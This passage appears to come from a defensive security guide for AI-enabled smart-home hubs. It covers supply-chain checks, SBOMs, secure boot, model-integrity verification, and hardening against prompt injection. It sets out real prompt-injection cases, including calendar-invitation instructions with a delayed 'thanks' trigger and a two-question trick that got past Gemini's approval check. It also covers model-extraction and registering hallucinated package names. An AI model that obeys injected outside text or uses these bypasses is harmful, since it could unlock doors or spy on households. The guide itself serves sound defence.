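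Pinning fails if an engineer updates the lock file while a malicious version is available. PyPI therefore recommends a *dependency cooldown*, a rule that refuses any version published within a set period, such as the last three days. The installer uv can enforce this with one line of configuration, `exclude-newer = "P3D"`, and the standard installer, pip, has a similar option. Three days would have been long enough to avoid the LiteLLM compromise. But a cooldown relies on other people to find the problem before it ends, so three days would not have helped against malware that stayed hidden for a month.

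A cooldown also delays genuine fixes. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip it for security updates by default. That is usually the right choice, but the maker then has to trust whoever labelled the release a security update.

A *reproducible build* produces exactly the same file every time from the same source code. If the maker builds its firmware on two separate machines with no shared cache and the hashes differ, something other than the source code has affected one of the builds. This would expose a tampered cache like the one at Ultralytics, but not a malicious package in the lock file, because both machines would include it. LiteLLM's developers ran a related check after the attack, comparing their earlier releases with the public source code. The same comparison would have exposed the two bad versions, because the malicious code was never in the source.

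None of these methods deals well with a package that should never have been in the project. An engineer might ask a coding model for a program to clean up microphone noise and get code that imports `hub-audio-denoise`, a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the engineer finds another package. But an attacker can ask the same model similar questions, see which invented names recur, and register one on PyPI with malware inside, so that the installation succeeds. A lock file would record the malicious package's correct hash, and a cooldown wouldn't help if the attacker had registered the name months earlier.

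PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. It says that attackers publish most malware as new packages, often with names that imitate popular ones, so a familiar-looking name is weak evidence that a package is genuine. The maker should require a person to identify the publisher of each package that is new to the project, as they would for a model, before approving it. Coding agents should also need this approval before they install such a package.

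### What goes into the bill of materials

When a flaw or compromise in a component becomes public, the maker has to find out quickly which of its products contain it. To do this, the maker searches a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a product. An AI-BOM also lists models and datasets. The two main formats, CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, can describe software, models and datasets.

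This is a shortened CycloneDX entry for the hub's person detector, with invented hashes:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "bom-ref": "person-detector",
  "publisher": "Example Hub Company",
  "name": "person-detector",
  "version": "2.1-int8",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c81f…" }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
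      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "upstream-detector",
      "version": "revision 5d20…",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4e1b…" }]
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "person detection",
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "hallway-pictures-2026-03" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The first hash identifies the weights in the firmware. The `pedigree` part identifies the weights the maker downloaded, and the last lines point to a separate entry for the pictures used in fine-tuning. The inference runtime and every library inside it each have their own entry. The hosted language model goes under "services", with its provider and version name but no hash, because the maker never receives the file.

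CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in more than a dozen countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which adds hashes and licences to the basic fields. It also applies to AI software and cloud services, although these may need extra fields. Under this guidance, SBOM authors should mark unknown information explicitly. For the detector, the SBOM should list the original training data as "unknown", because an assessor could take a blank to mean there was none.

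In May 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a list of extra fields for AI to add to a software bill of materials (SBOM). According to SecurityWeek, the fields cover each model's hash and licence, the datasets, the underlying hardware and software, and security controls, and none of them are mandatory. Some laws do require an ordinary SBOM. The agencies warn that the list is "not sufficient" by itself and needs to feed into tools that track vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

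### Following one flaw through the list

Suppose the hub's fallback language model shipped with firmware 4.0, which contains build b8200 of llama.cpp. In August 2026 the maker learns of CVE-2026-43631, one of the two severe server flaws. CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities.

To check whether the component is present, the maker searches the SBOM of every firmware version it still supports and finds llama.cpp in 4.0 and later. The search has to include nested components, because programs such as Ollama and LM Studio contain llama.cpp but may be listed only under their own names. Firmware without an SBOM counts as "unknown" until someone has checked it.

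Matching version numbers can miss a known flaw. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), the official record of the flaw, ends its range for automatic matching at build b9060, but Tokarev and Itach found the flaw still present in b9445. A scanner that relied on this range would correctly flag the hub's b8200, but it would stop flagging the hub if the maker updated to b9445, which is still vulnerable.

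Whether an attacker can reach the llama.cpp flaw on the hub depends on the hub's settings. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* states that the flaw doesn't affect programs that use llama.cpp without its server, or servers with the idle option off. The flaw's severity score of 9.2 out of 10 doesn't reflect how the hub uses llama.cpp.

| How the hub runs llama.cpp | Can an attacker reach the flaw? |
|---|---|
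| As a library, without the server | No |
| Server with the idle option off | No |
| Server with the idle option on, accepting requests only from the hub's own software | Only after taking over another program on the hub, unless that software forwards outside requests |
| Server with the idle option on, accepting requests from the home network | Yes, from any device in the house, including a hijacked TV box |

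Engineers should confirm the settings on a real hub, since the design documents may describe a plan from two years ago. In its August 2026 notes in the record, CISA lists no known exploitation and rates the attack as hard to automate, but gives total control of the program as the worst result. If the settings match the last row and the device operates a lock, the flaw still belongs near the top of the week's work.

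**Which devices have it?** The update service records which firmware each hub runs. Suppose 38,000 of 100,000 hubs run version 4.0 or later, and 2,500 of those haven't connected for a month. The maker can't update those 2,500 until they reconnect, so it should also notify their owners.

**Can the maker fix it within the support period?** Turning off the idle option removes the danger at once but keeps the fallback model in memory all the time. The maker can send that change in a signed update within days. For a full repair, the maker must apply the researchers' patch or find a later build that really contains a fix, then repeat the hub's tests. If the maker carries its own patch, it must reapply it to each new version until the project adopts a fix. A hub whose support ends next month should get the settings change now, because the full repair may come too late.

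The maker then publishes its conclusion in a machine-readable statement called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which marks the product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Here the maker marks firmware 3 and earlier as "not affected" and gives the reason that they don't contain llama.cpp. This saves a retailer or assessor from repeating the work.

### When the hosted model changes

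The same routine doesn't work for the hosted language model, because the device maker has no file to hash, can't keep an old copy, and won't find a published vulnerability record when a new version starts to misunderstand a command such as "lock the back door".

AI companies often offer both a general model name, such as `assistant-large`, which leads to the current version, and a dated name, such as `assistant-large-2026-09-01`, which leads to one specific version. (Both names are invented.) The hub should use the dated name to prevent surprise replacements. The company may still change its safety filters or the software that runs the model, but a small set of test requests, repeated every day, can reveal such changes.

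The provider will eventually retire the dated version too. A hub with five years of support will probably outlast several hosted models, so the contract should guarantee a notice period in which both the old and new versions are available and the maker can compare their responses to the same requests. Even a better model can break the product. If the new version writes `unlock_door("front_door")` where the old one wrote `unlock_door("front")`, the control software will reject a sensible request.

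The tests should include requests that the model ought to refuse, and calendar entries with hidden instructions. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the maker has to repeat each test and compare failure rates. Even a perfect result leaves a lot of room for error. If a model fails on 1% of such requests, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

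300 passes make a failure rate above 1% unlikely, but can't rule out a rate just below it. With 100,000 hubs and one such request a day in each home, a rate that high could mean nearly 1,000 failures a day. The re-test can catch a clear decline before customers notice it, but it can't replace the output check.

### When the hosted model is unavailable

An outage at the AI company, at the maker's cloud service or in the household's internet connection can leave the hub with no language model. The safest design keeps basic functions independent of the model, so that the light switches, the door key and the heating schedule still work during an outage.

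A request already sent when the connection drops needs more care. Suppose somebody says "unlock the front door", nothing happens, and they use their key. If the cloud service saves the request and carries it out when the connection returns 20 minutes later, the door unlocks with nobody there. Requests for physical actions should expire within seconds, and the hub should tell the household that the request failed.

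Automatic retries cause a similar problem. The hub may switch on the heater but lose the connection before confirming it. If the service then resends a "toggle" command, the heater turns off again. Repeating a command to set the heater to "on" would leave it on.

Some makers will want a second AI company as a backup in case the first has an outage. But the second model needs all the same tests, and the software that switches between the two, such as the popular LiteLLM, is one more dependency.

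A fallback on the hub works without the internet, but it needs a small local speech recogniser because the hub normally sends speech to the cloud for conversion into text. For a few commands, that recogniser and a fixed list of phrases may be enough. Adding a small language model lets the hub understand more ways of asking, but the model makes more mistakes, as Saxton's did with the garage light.

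The fallback used when the hosted model is unreachable should do less than the model, for example controlling only lights and heating within fixed limits. An attacker can cause an outage by jamming the home's Wi-Fi, so a fallback that skipped the front door PIN would become the easiest way into the home.

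## Protecting the model on the device and during updates

A fallback language model on the hub, like the person detector and the wake-word model, is a file that somebody can copy or change. Even if the maker checked where each model came from, an attacker who gains write access to the hub's storage can replace it afterwards. The hub itself therefore needs to confirm that a model is the one the maker approved before running it.

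### From a key in the chip to the model file

*Secure boot* is a series of signature checks that starts from a key nobody can change after the device leaves the factory. Espressif's *Secure Boot v2* describes the steps for the ESP32-P4, a chip for small connected devices.

1. At the factory, the maker stores a hash of its public key in the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite.
2. At power-on, the chip runs a short program from permanent memory. This program checks the *bootloader*, the software that starts everything else. The key attached to the bootloader must match the fuses, and the signature must match the bootloader.
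3. The bootloader checks the application, the device's main software, in the same way and runs it only if the signature is valid.

On a larger chip that runs Linux, the bootloader checks the operating system, which can then check the programs and files it loads.

Secure boot often doesn't check the model. According to *Model Selection and Loading*, Espressif's speech software keeps its wake-word models in a separate data partition (a reserved area of storage) labelled "model", and developers can update the application without touching that partition. The secure boot guide lists only the bootloader and the application as software the chip checks, so a maker that follows both guides shouldn't assume that anything checks the models. If nothing does, an attacker who can write to the partition could install a wake-word model that keeps the device listening all the time, and the device would still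 start normally.

Storing models separately lets makers send out a new 50 MB detector without resending all the firmware. They can close the gap by putting their public key in the signed application, which uses it to verify a signed list of the model files' hashes before the runtime opens any of them. The list also has to cover the model's graph, which specifies which calculations to run and in what order, because *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors in the graph that a hash of the weights alone would miss.

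### Copying and altering models in shipped products

Most of the evidence on how well products protect their models comes from phones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) collected 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of those, 602 (41%) stored their models without protection. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that the same research found 66% of the protected models could still be extracted, and that a later tool could run 82.73% of the models it took from apps.

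Apple's own models aren't much harder to read. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante et al., 2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368 (32%). The files include many copies of the same model from different systems, so the share of distinct models with readable weights may not be 32%.

They also altered two models on a virtual iPhone after jailbreaking it, which removes Apple's restrictions on what software can do. One of the models helps rank suggestions. Changing four of its weights (16 bytes) reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs and left the eighth tied. In the code they inspected, nothing checked the model file when it loaded.

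An attacker couldn't have made that edit on a normal iPhone, even with full administrator rights. The model was on Apple's sealed system volume, which the phone verifies at start-up and keeps read-only, and restarting the phone brought back the original answers. But Apple also delivers some models separately from the operating system, outside the sealed volume. The experiment didn't alter any of those, so it doesn't show how well Apple protects them.

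None of these studies included home hubs or cameras, but there is little reason to expect better results from those devices. *Smart App Attack* (2022) notes that an embedded Linux device can run a model straight from its storage, with no app package to unpack, and that an attacker can recover a model from a microcontroller's program code.

### What a check costs

Verifying a signature is quick. Espressif gives 2.4 to 10.3 milliseconds on the ESP32-P4, depending on the type of signature. Computing the hash takes longer because the hub has to read the whole file. If the hub can hash 100 MB a second, the times are:

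| Model | Size | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | 50 MB | 0.5 seconds |
| Saxton's small language model | 768 MB | 7.7 seconds |
| Larger language model | 4 GB | 40 seconds |

Users are unlikely to notice a half-second delay at start-up, but forty seconds would matter, particularly after a power cut, when the household may want the lights on. For comparison, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones, report that a protection system called MMGuard added an average of 449 milliseconds to app start-up, partly because it had to unscramble the weights.

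A *hash tree* lets the hub start using a large file before it has hashed all of it. For the 4 GB model, the maker's program builds the tree like this:

1. It divides the file into 976,563 blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one.
2. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in a block. The program packs the hashes into 7,630 blocks and hashes those.
3. The new hashes fill 60 blocks, and the program hashes those too.
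4. The last 60 hashes fit in a single block. The hash of that block is the *root hash*, and the maker signs it.

When the runtime reads one block of weights, the operating system hashes that block and the three blocks above it in the tree, and compares the last result with the root hash. Hashing these 16 KB takes about 0.16 milliseconds. If anyone has changed even one weight in the block, a comparison fails and so does the read. The tree takes up 31.5 MB, about 1/127 of the file's size. *fs-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the same overhead for large files.

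The tree saves less time with a language model, because most language models use nearly all their weights for every token. The hub must therefore check all 4 GB before producing the first word. The tree moves the 40-second check from start-up to the first request, unless the hub loads the model in the background while the lights and heating already work. A chip with dedicated hashing hardware would shorten the wait.

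Linux offers hash trees in two forms. dm-verity protects a whole read-only partition and suits models that arrive with the firmware, while fs-verity protects single files and suits models that the maker updates separately. With fs-verity, an attacker could replace the protected file with an ordinary one that has no tree, and Linux would normally still open it. The program that loads the model must therefore get the file's verified hash and reject any file that doesn't have the right one.

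Some settings weaken the protection. The Linux kernel documentation page *dm-verity* describes a mode that checks each block only the first time the device reads it. This reduces the load on a slow chip, but it misses changes an attacker makes while the hub is running. Another mode logs a corrupted block but still lets the read go ahead, which may be useful in a laboratory but would be a serious mistake in a product.

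If the hub runs an ordinary hash check on a file and then reopens the file to load it, an attacker can swap the file in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this gap in systems that verify a model on one processor and then run it on another. A hash tree avoids the gap. An ordinary hash check can also avoid it if the hub copies the file into memory once, then hashes and runs that copy. Neither method helps against an attacker who can change the hub's memory after the check.

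### Updating a model safely

A model works properly only with the software and settings it was built for, so an update has to replace all three together. The maker should sign a package whose manifest names the model, software and settings.

| Entry in the manifest | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Device type | A hub installs a detector built for another camera |
| Release number | An attacker reinstalls an old version with a known flaw |
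| Name and hash of every model file | A file is altered, missing or extra |
| Preprocessing version | The model receives pictures in the wrong form |
| Runtime version | The runtime performs a calculation differently |
| Prompt version | The fallback language model receives instructions written for another model |

*BadEngram* (2026) includes a working example of such a check for language models with an extra memory component, which is either built into the model's files or packaged separately. If the memory is separate, the signed manifest ties it to a specific model version. In a test on a model with built-in memory, the check accepted the original and, after the researchers installed their backdoor, flagged exactly the six parts they had altered. Like any signature check, it would accept a malicious model that the publisher had signed.

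Suppose the hub is running release 41 and the maker sends out release 42. The hub has two storage *slots*, each big enough for a complete release.

1. The hub downloads release 42 into the empty slot while release 41 keeps running. If the power fails, the hub loses only the download.
2. It checks the signature, the device type, the release number and every hash.
3. It marks release 42 as "on trial" and restarts with it.
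4. It runs a self-test. Stored pictures and recordings go through the complete path, including preprocessing, and the hub compares the results with the answers the maker got in the laboratory.
5. If the test passes, release 42 becomes the normal version. If the test fails, or the hub crashes before finishing it, the bootloader returns to release 41.

The self-test catches only faults that appear at once. Those that take weeks to show up in customers' homes require monitoring.

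Two slots double the storage a model needs. A 50 MB detector then takes only 100 MB, but a 4 GB language model takes 8 GB. A maker of cheap hubs might store one copy of the language model and have the hub fall back on a fixed list of phrases if an update fails.

The automatic return to an earlier version conflicts with protection against old versions. Release 41's signature stays valid even after release 42 fixes a flaw, so an attacker could offer the hub release 41 again and then exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the hub stores a minimum release number in a counter that can only increase, and rejects any lower release. But if the hub raised the minimum to 42 before the self-test, and the test failed, it would have no version it was allowed to start.

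The hub should therefore raise the minimum only after release 42 has passed its self-test. It can't return to release 41 after that, so it should copy release 42 into the other slot as a spare. The maker should raise the minimum only for releases that fix security flaws, because each increase removes a version the hub could go back to. An attacker might still try to keep the hub on the flawed release by making the self-test fail every time, so the hub should report repeated failures to the maker.

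The maker has to get the bootloader right before the first sale, because Espressif's bootloader can't be updated over the internet. A fault in the code that chooses between slots would remain for the life of the hub. The signing key is easier to replace. The ESP32-P4 stores up to three keys, so if one leaks, the maker can sign the next release with another and permanently disable the leaked one.

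### Valid files that don't work together

The manifest lists preprocessing because a mismatch there may produce no error. A camera records each pixel as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose the old detector expected these numbers scaled to between 0 and 1, and the new one expects them between −1 and 1. If the maker ships the new detector but forgets to update the scaling, the detector will receive numbers in the wrong range.

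| Pixel | New detector should receive | It receives | How it interprets that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −1.00 | 0.00 | Mid-grey |
| Dark grey (64) | −0.50 | 0.25 | Light grey |
| White (255) | 1.00 | 1.00 | White |

The new detector gets a washed-out picture in which nothing is darker than mid-grey. The picture has the right dimensions, every pixel value is in the permitted range, and all the signatures are valid. The detector may still find people in a bright kitchen but miss somebody in a dark hallway, so it could pass a self-test that uses only daytime pictures.

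An attacker can cause the same kind of failure deliberately. *Beyond the Model* (2023) changed how Android apps prepared pictures without changing the models, so a check on the model file alone would not have detected the attack. The researchers got their code into 261 of 320 apps (82%), and most of the apps they then tested no longer worked properly, whatever picture they received.

Agyemang and colleagues may have found an accidental case in Apple's filter for text messages. The filter relies on a separate file that turns words into numbers. In one session, the Brazilian Portuguese version couldn't find this file and failed to load, which made the problem obvious. In tests on a Mac, it loaded without an error but classified only 11 of 20 messages correctly, because it labelled nearly all of them transactional. An Indian English version classified all 20 correctly, and its description differed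 from the Brazilian Portuguese one only in the word file it named. The researchers suspect the word file but haven't confirmed it, and 20 messages is a small test.

### Secrecy and integrity

Makers protect models to stop competitors from copying weights that were expensive to train (*secrecy*) and to stop attackers from changing what a home hub does (*integrity*). These goals call for different measures. Integrity matters far more to a household than secrecy, and a maker can provide it even for a model that anyone may read, just as a published document can have a valid signature.

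Secrecy is also much easier to break than integrity. If every hub contains the same detector, an attacker needs to extract it only once, and can buy a hub, take it apart and take as long as they need. *Mind Your Weight(s)* found that 18 models extracted from apps affected 347 apps, because developers reuse models. Breaking integrity on one's own hub does not affect other homes unless the hubs share a secret or accept commands from one another.

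Keeping a model secret does make it somewhat safer. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, extracted a model from SafetyCore, an Android service that blurs nude pictures in Google Messages. They found the file on a Pixel 6 phone by searching for the four characters that identify its format. With the model's weights, they could calculate small changes to a picture that made the model misjudge it. A burglar could try the same against the hub's person detector by wearing a jacket with a calculated pattern, but this is harder than editing a picture file because the pattern has to work through a camera and from several angles.

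Research on defences has concentrated on keeping models secret. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with model theft, but half of the proposed defences aimed to prevent it. About a third of the attack papers dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, and none of the defence papers addressed those. A maker buying a "model protection" product should ask which of the two problems it solves.

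### Encryption, isolated processors and attestation

| Protection | What it stops | Cost on cheap hardware | What an owner with tools can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file with a signature check | Altered or swapped models | Hashing time | Copy the model |
| Encrypted file | Reading the model from a removed storage chip | Low if the chip has encryption hardware and a protected key | Copy the decrypted model from memory |
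| Trusted execution environment | Reading or changing the model from the ordinary operating system | A suitable chip, scarce protected memory and months of engineering | Measure power use, or record the model's answers and train a copy on them |
| Remote attestation | A modified hub obtaining keys or commands from the cloud | A secret key in each hub and a server to check the evidence | Use the hub offline, or alter parts that it doesn't measure |

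Encryption protects a model only while it is in storage, because the runtime has to decrypt the weights to use them. Guyomard and colleagues explain that someone who controls the device can intercept the model at that moment fairly easily, because most runtimes are open source and the loading function is easy to find. Obfuscation, which scrambles a model's structure so that a copy is hard to use, also gives only partial protection. Huang and colleagues cite a tool that cut the share of weights an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory. On a hub with little memory to spare, that is a large increase for protecting about half the weights.

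A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of the processor with its own protected memory, which the ordinary operating system can't read. Huang and colleagues report that running a language model inside one on a phone-type chip delayed the first token by 5.2% to 28.3% and slowed later ones by 1.3% to 4.9%. Those delays are modest, but the developers had to build special support for the AI processor, and Huang and colleagues found no widely used software that provides it for ordinary device makers. According to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, obfuscation and even standard network encryption are too demanding for the smallest chips, but secure boot is still practical.

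Someone with physical access can learn about a model without reading its memory. In *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel*, Huang and colleagues monitored the power consumption of a Jetson Nano, a small AI computer, while it ran different models. Their attack succeeded up to 96.7% of the time under the easier of two test conditions and 87.5% under the harder one. They describe the method as revealing a model's architecture, so an attacker would still need the weights.

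*Remote attestation* lets a server check what software a device has started. Suppose the hub must renew a credential every 24 hours to keep receiving lock commands from the cloud. At each renewal, the server sends the hub a new random number. Security hardware in the hub signs that number together with the hashes it recorded at start-up, and the server renews the credential only if the hashes match an approved release. The random number prevents an altered hub from resending an earlier valid response. The hashes have to cover the model files, or a hub with a swapped detector would still pass. Hashes taken at start-up also can't reveal later changes in memory.

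Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, builds its advice on this method. It tells organisations to make two checks before they release weights, keys or data to a device. They should use attestation to check whether they can trust the system that will run the model, and provenance to check whether they can trust the model and other files. Both checks are necessary because an approved system can load a poisoned model, and a clean model can run on a compromised system. Microsoft also recommends treating each release as a lease that, like the 24-hour credential, expires without fresh evidence.

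The guidance is sound, but it is written more for organisations such as factories, hospitals and shops than for households. The customer is supposed to check the evidence and decide what to release. A family has no list of approved hashes and nobody to compare them, so the hub's maker has to do the checking and the family has to trust the maker. Microsoft also relies on physical controls for what measurement can't detect, and a hub in a family kitchen has no such controls. Microsoft's advice on lost connections does apply to homes. An offline device should keep enforcing its rules locally and postpone risky operations that it can't verify. The hub, for example, would keep the lights working but delay a request for a new lock credential.

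### The owner's right to inspect and replace software

Secure boot also prevents the hub's owner from installing their own software. Once the maker turns it on, the ESP32-P4 runs only software signed with a key that matches its fuses.

Owners have good reasons to want that choice. A hub may work for ten years but receive updates for only five. Without replacement software, the owner must then keep an unpatched lock controller or throw it away. Outside inspection also protects other customers. If SharkNinja had protected its vacuums better against their owners, tokay0 might not have found the cloud flaw.

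The objection is that the hub can't distinguish its owner from anyone else holding it. A former partner left alone with it for ten minutes, or someone selling it second-hand, could install software that records the kitchen.

The right to inspect a model is easier to grant than the right to modify it, because reading a model doesn't change it. The maker can publish the hashes of each release and let owners export the model files. This gives up only secrecy, and a determined buyer could probably extract the files anyway.

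Replacing the hub's software needs more care. The hub could require a button press inside the case and confirmation from the owner's account, then erase its stored passwords and cloud credential, and announce at every start that it is running unofficial software. The maker could also reserve one of the chip's three key positions for a key unique to each hub, and give the owner that key when support ends. The maker has to plan this before production, because Espressif advises makers to permanently disable unused positions in the factory so that an attacker can't add a key later. A hub with replaced software would fail remote attestation, so the maker's cloud could stop sending it lock commands while the owner's software still ran the lights and heating.

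## Hardening the prompt and context pipeline

Secure boot, hash trees and attestation can confirm that the hub runs the models its maker approved. They don't cover the text the language model reads, which changes with every request. Prompt injection works through that text, so the maker also has to decide what may enter the context, identify who could have written it, and decide what the model may do after reading it.

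### What the language model reads

Suppose the maker adds three features that customers have asked for. The hub can now read out messages from the owner's phone, look things up on the web and remember preferences. For each request, the cloud service assembles the context from some or all of these parts:

| Part | Who can write or influence it |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The maker's staff |
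| Speech transcript | Anyone the microphone can hear |
| Device names | The household, and any gadget that suggests its own name |
| Memory | The model, from earlier conversations |
| Calendar entries | Anyone who can send an invitation |
| Messages | Anyone with the owner's number or username |
| Web pages | The site's owner, its advertisers and people who post comments |
| Tool results | The company behind each connected service |

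The maker fully controls only the system prompt. Calendar entries, messages, web pages and most tool results are *outside text*, meaning somebody outside the household could have written them.

Legitimate companies, as well as criminals, put instructions in outside text. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts designed to obtain local data and operating instructions, as an anti-abuse measure. The company has promised to stop.

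All the parts reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so a calendar title enters its calculations the same way the system prompt does. The model has no separate input for commands, and the service can't set a token to "data only".

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as their name, so an attacker could type a name that contained a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command's structure before adding the name. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* why this solution doesn't work for language models. SQL's grammar lets software tell exactly where the command ends and the name begins. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and the paper cites measurements in which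 neither prompting nor extra training reliably made models keep instructions and data apart.

The model also can't ignore every instruction in outside text. If a plumber's message asks for the heating to be off by nine, and the owner tells the hub to do what the plumber needs, the model has to follow the message.

### The calendar-invitation attack

Nassi and colleagues used invitations to attack Google's Gemini assistants, showing how outside text can control a motor. The attack had four stages.

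1. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, worded so that the calendar data seemed to have ended and the instructions seemed to come from the user.
2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini's calendar part fetched the titles and passed them to the central model.
3. Nothing happened yet, because the instructions told Gemini to wait for an ordinary word such as "thanks".
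4. The victim thanked Gemini for reading out the events. The central model then started the part that controls the home, which opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation.

The researchers used only their own accounts and homes. They list 14 scenarios in five classes:

| What the attack does | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Changes what the assistant says | Offensive speech, spam, phishing |
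| Alters its long-term memory | Disinformation |
| Misuses the calendar's own tools | Deleting or adding events |
| Starts another part of the assistant | Windows, boiler, lights |
| Starts another app on the phone | File download, finding the victim's location, live video through Zoom, theft of meeting titles, theft of email subjects, a self-spreading worm |

The paper presents all 14 as demonstrated but describes experiments for only 11. It argues that phishing and the worm would work because closely related attacks did, and it takes the disinformation case from someone else's earlier research.

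Google had divided the assistant into separate parts, but this didn't stop the attack. The calendar part had to pass the invitation's title to the central model so that the assistant could read appointments aloud.

The delay mattered because Google's protections stopped injected text from immediately starting an unrelated part of Gemini. When the victim said "thanks", Gemini treated this as a new request from the user, although the attacker's instructions were still in the conversation. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this technique earlier.

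Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes, and rolled them out before the researchers published. Google's full statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair posted on the study's website, lists three main measures. Gemini now asks users to approve risky operations, including control of devices. It also checks links more strictly and uses a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google calls the techniques "theoretical" in the statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks opening real windows.

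### The WhatsApp flaw

On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google gave the researchers its statement, the security company SafeBreach reported a way around the new protections. The company's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes how a message in WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or another app could carry the instructions, which entered Gemini's context when the victim asked it to read out notifications.

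Some of the earlier fixes still worked. Gemini no longer let injected text start one tool after another, and it refused every time the researcher tried the old delayed trigger. But it opened the window if its last message was "Do you want to open the window?" and the user had replied yes. The researcher concluded that Google's check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply to see whether the user had agreed.

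The attacker could influence Gemini's last output, so the researcher made it contain two questions. One asked for permission to open the window, in a form the victim would not understand or hear. The other was harmless and in the victim's own language. The victim answered "yes" to the harmless question, and the check accepted this as permission to open the window. The same method started a Zoom call that showed live video of the victim.

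Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped these attacks. It made the change on its own servers, and researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims (Jungco, 2026, *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*).

The first fixes stopped the published technique, but attackers could still put text into the conversation, which the new check relied on. The hub should never unlock a door on a spoken "yes" if outside text could have shaped the question. SafeBreach argues more broadly that attackers will keep finding ways through as long as a single model receives both the system's instructions and the user's. That argument still applies because the latest fix is another classifier.

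### Comparing the defences

Most published defences have impressive results on AgentDojo, a set of 97 test tasks for AI agents, but only six of those tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 harder tasks, such as shopping and managing email. All of them require replanning and require the agent to follow some helpful instruction that it finds in outside text. Combining these tasks with injected instructions produces 560 attack cases.

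This table gives their results with the language model GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. The figures for tasks completed are from runs without an attack.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Hides tools that the request doesn't seem to need | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
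| PromptGuard2 | Discards outside text that a classifier flags | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | The same, with a stricter classifier | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | Uses a model trained to ignore injected instructions | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Progent | Sets rules on tools for each request | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any change to the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Plans everything before reading outside text | 0.0% | 0.0% |

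GPT-4o is an old model, and the attack was a fixed one that newer models have probably seen in training. Li and colleagues chose older models partly for that reason. The attack rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would behave, but the loss of usefulness is more informative. That loss is probably larger than a hub's customers would experience, because AgentDyn's tasks average about seven steps and "turn on the hall light" takes one.

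### Fewer sources and fewer permissions

The simplest protection is to leave text out. If the hub never reads messages, attackers can't use them to attack it, and the household loses only the features that depend on messages. The maker can also limit how much the hub reads from each source. For the calendar, the hub could use only invitations that someone in the household has accepted, and pass only the start time and the first 60 characters of the title to the model. A short title leaves less room for malicious instructions but can still contain some.

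The service can narrow permissions in the same way. A question about the calendar needs only the tool that reads the calendar, so the service can leave the lock and heating tools out of that request. Tool Filter automates this by choosing the tools at the start. In AgentDyn, it cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 4.2%, but it often hid tools that the agent needed later. A hub with a dozen tools and mostly one-step requests would lose much less functionality.

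The choice of interface also limits what an agent can do. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent for Home Assistant, a popular home-automation program. Home Assistant's own interface for language models covers only the devices the owner exposes to it and excludes administrative tasks. The researchers found this too narrow, so they wrote their own tools and gave the user a way to withdraw access instantly. They also kept critical devices out of the test home. A maker selling a hub that opens doors should start with the narrow interface and add tools one at a time.

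### Labelling text by its source

Spotlighting puts markers around outside text, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between them. The service should choose new random markers for each request. If the markers were fixed, an attacker could write the closing marker into a calendar title and add instructions after it, as if the outside text had ended.

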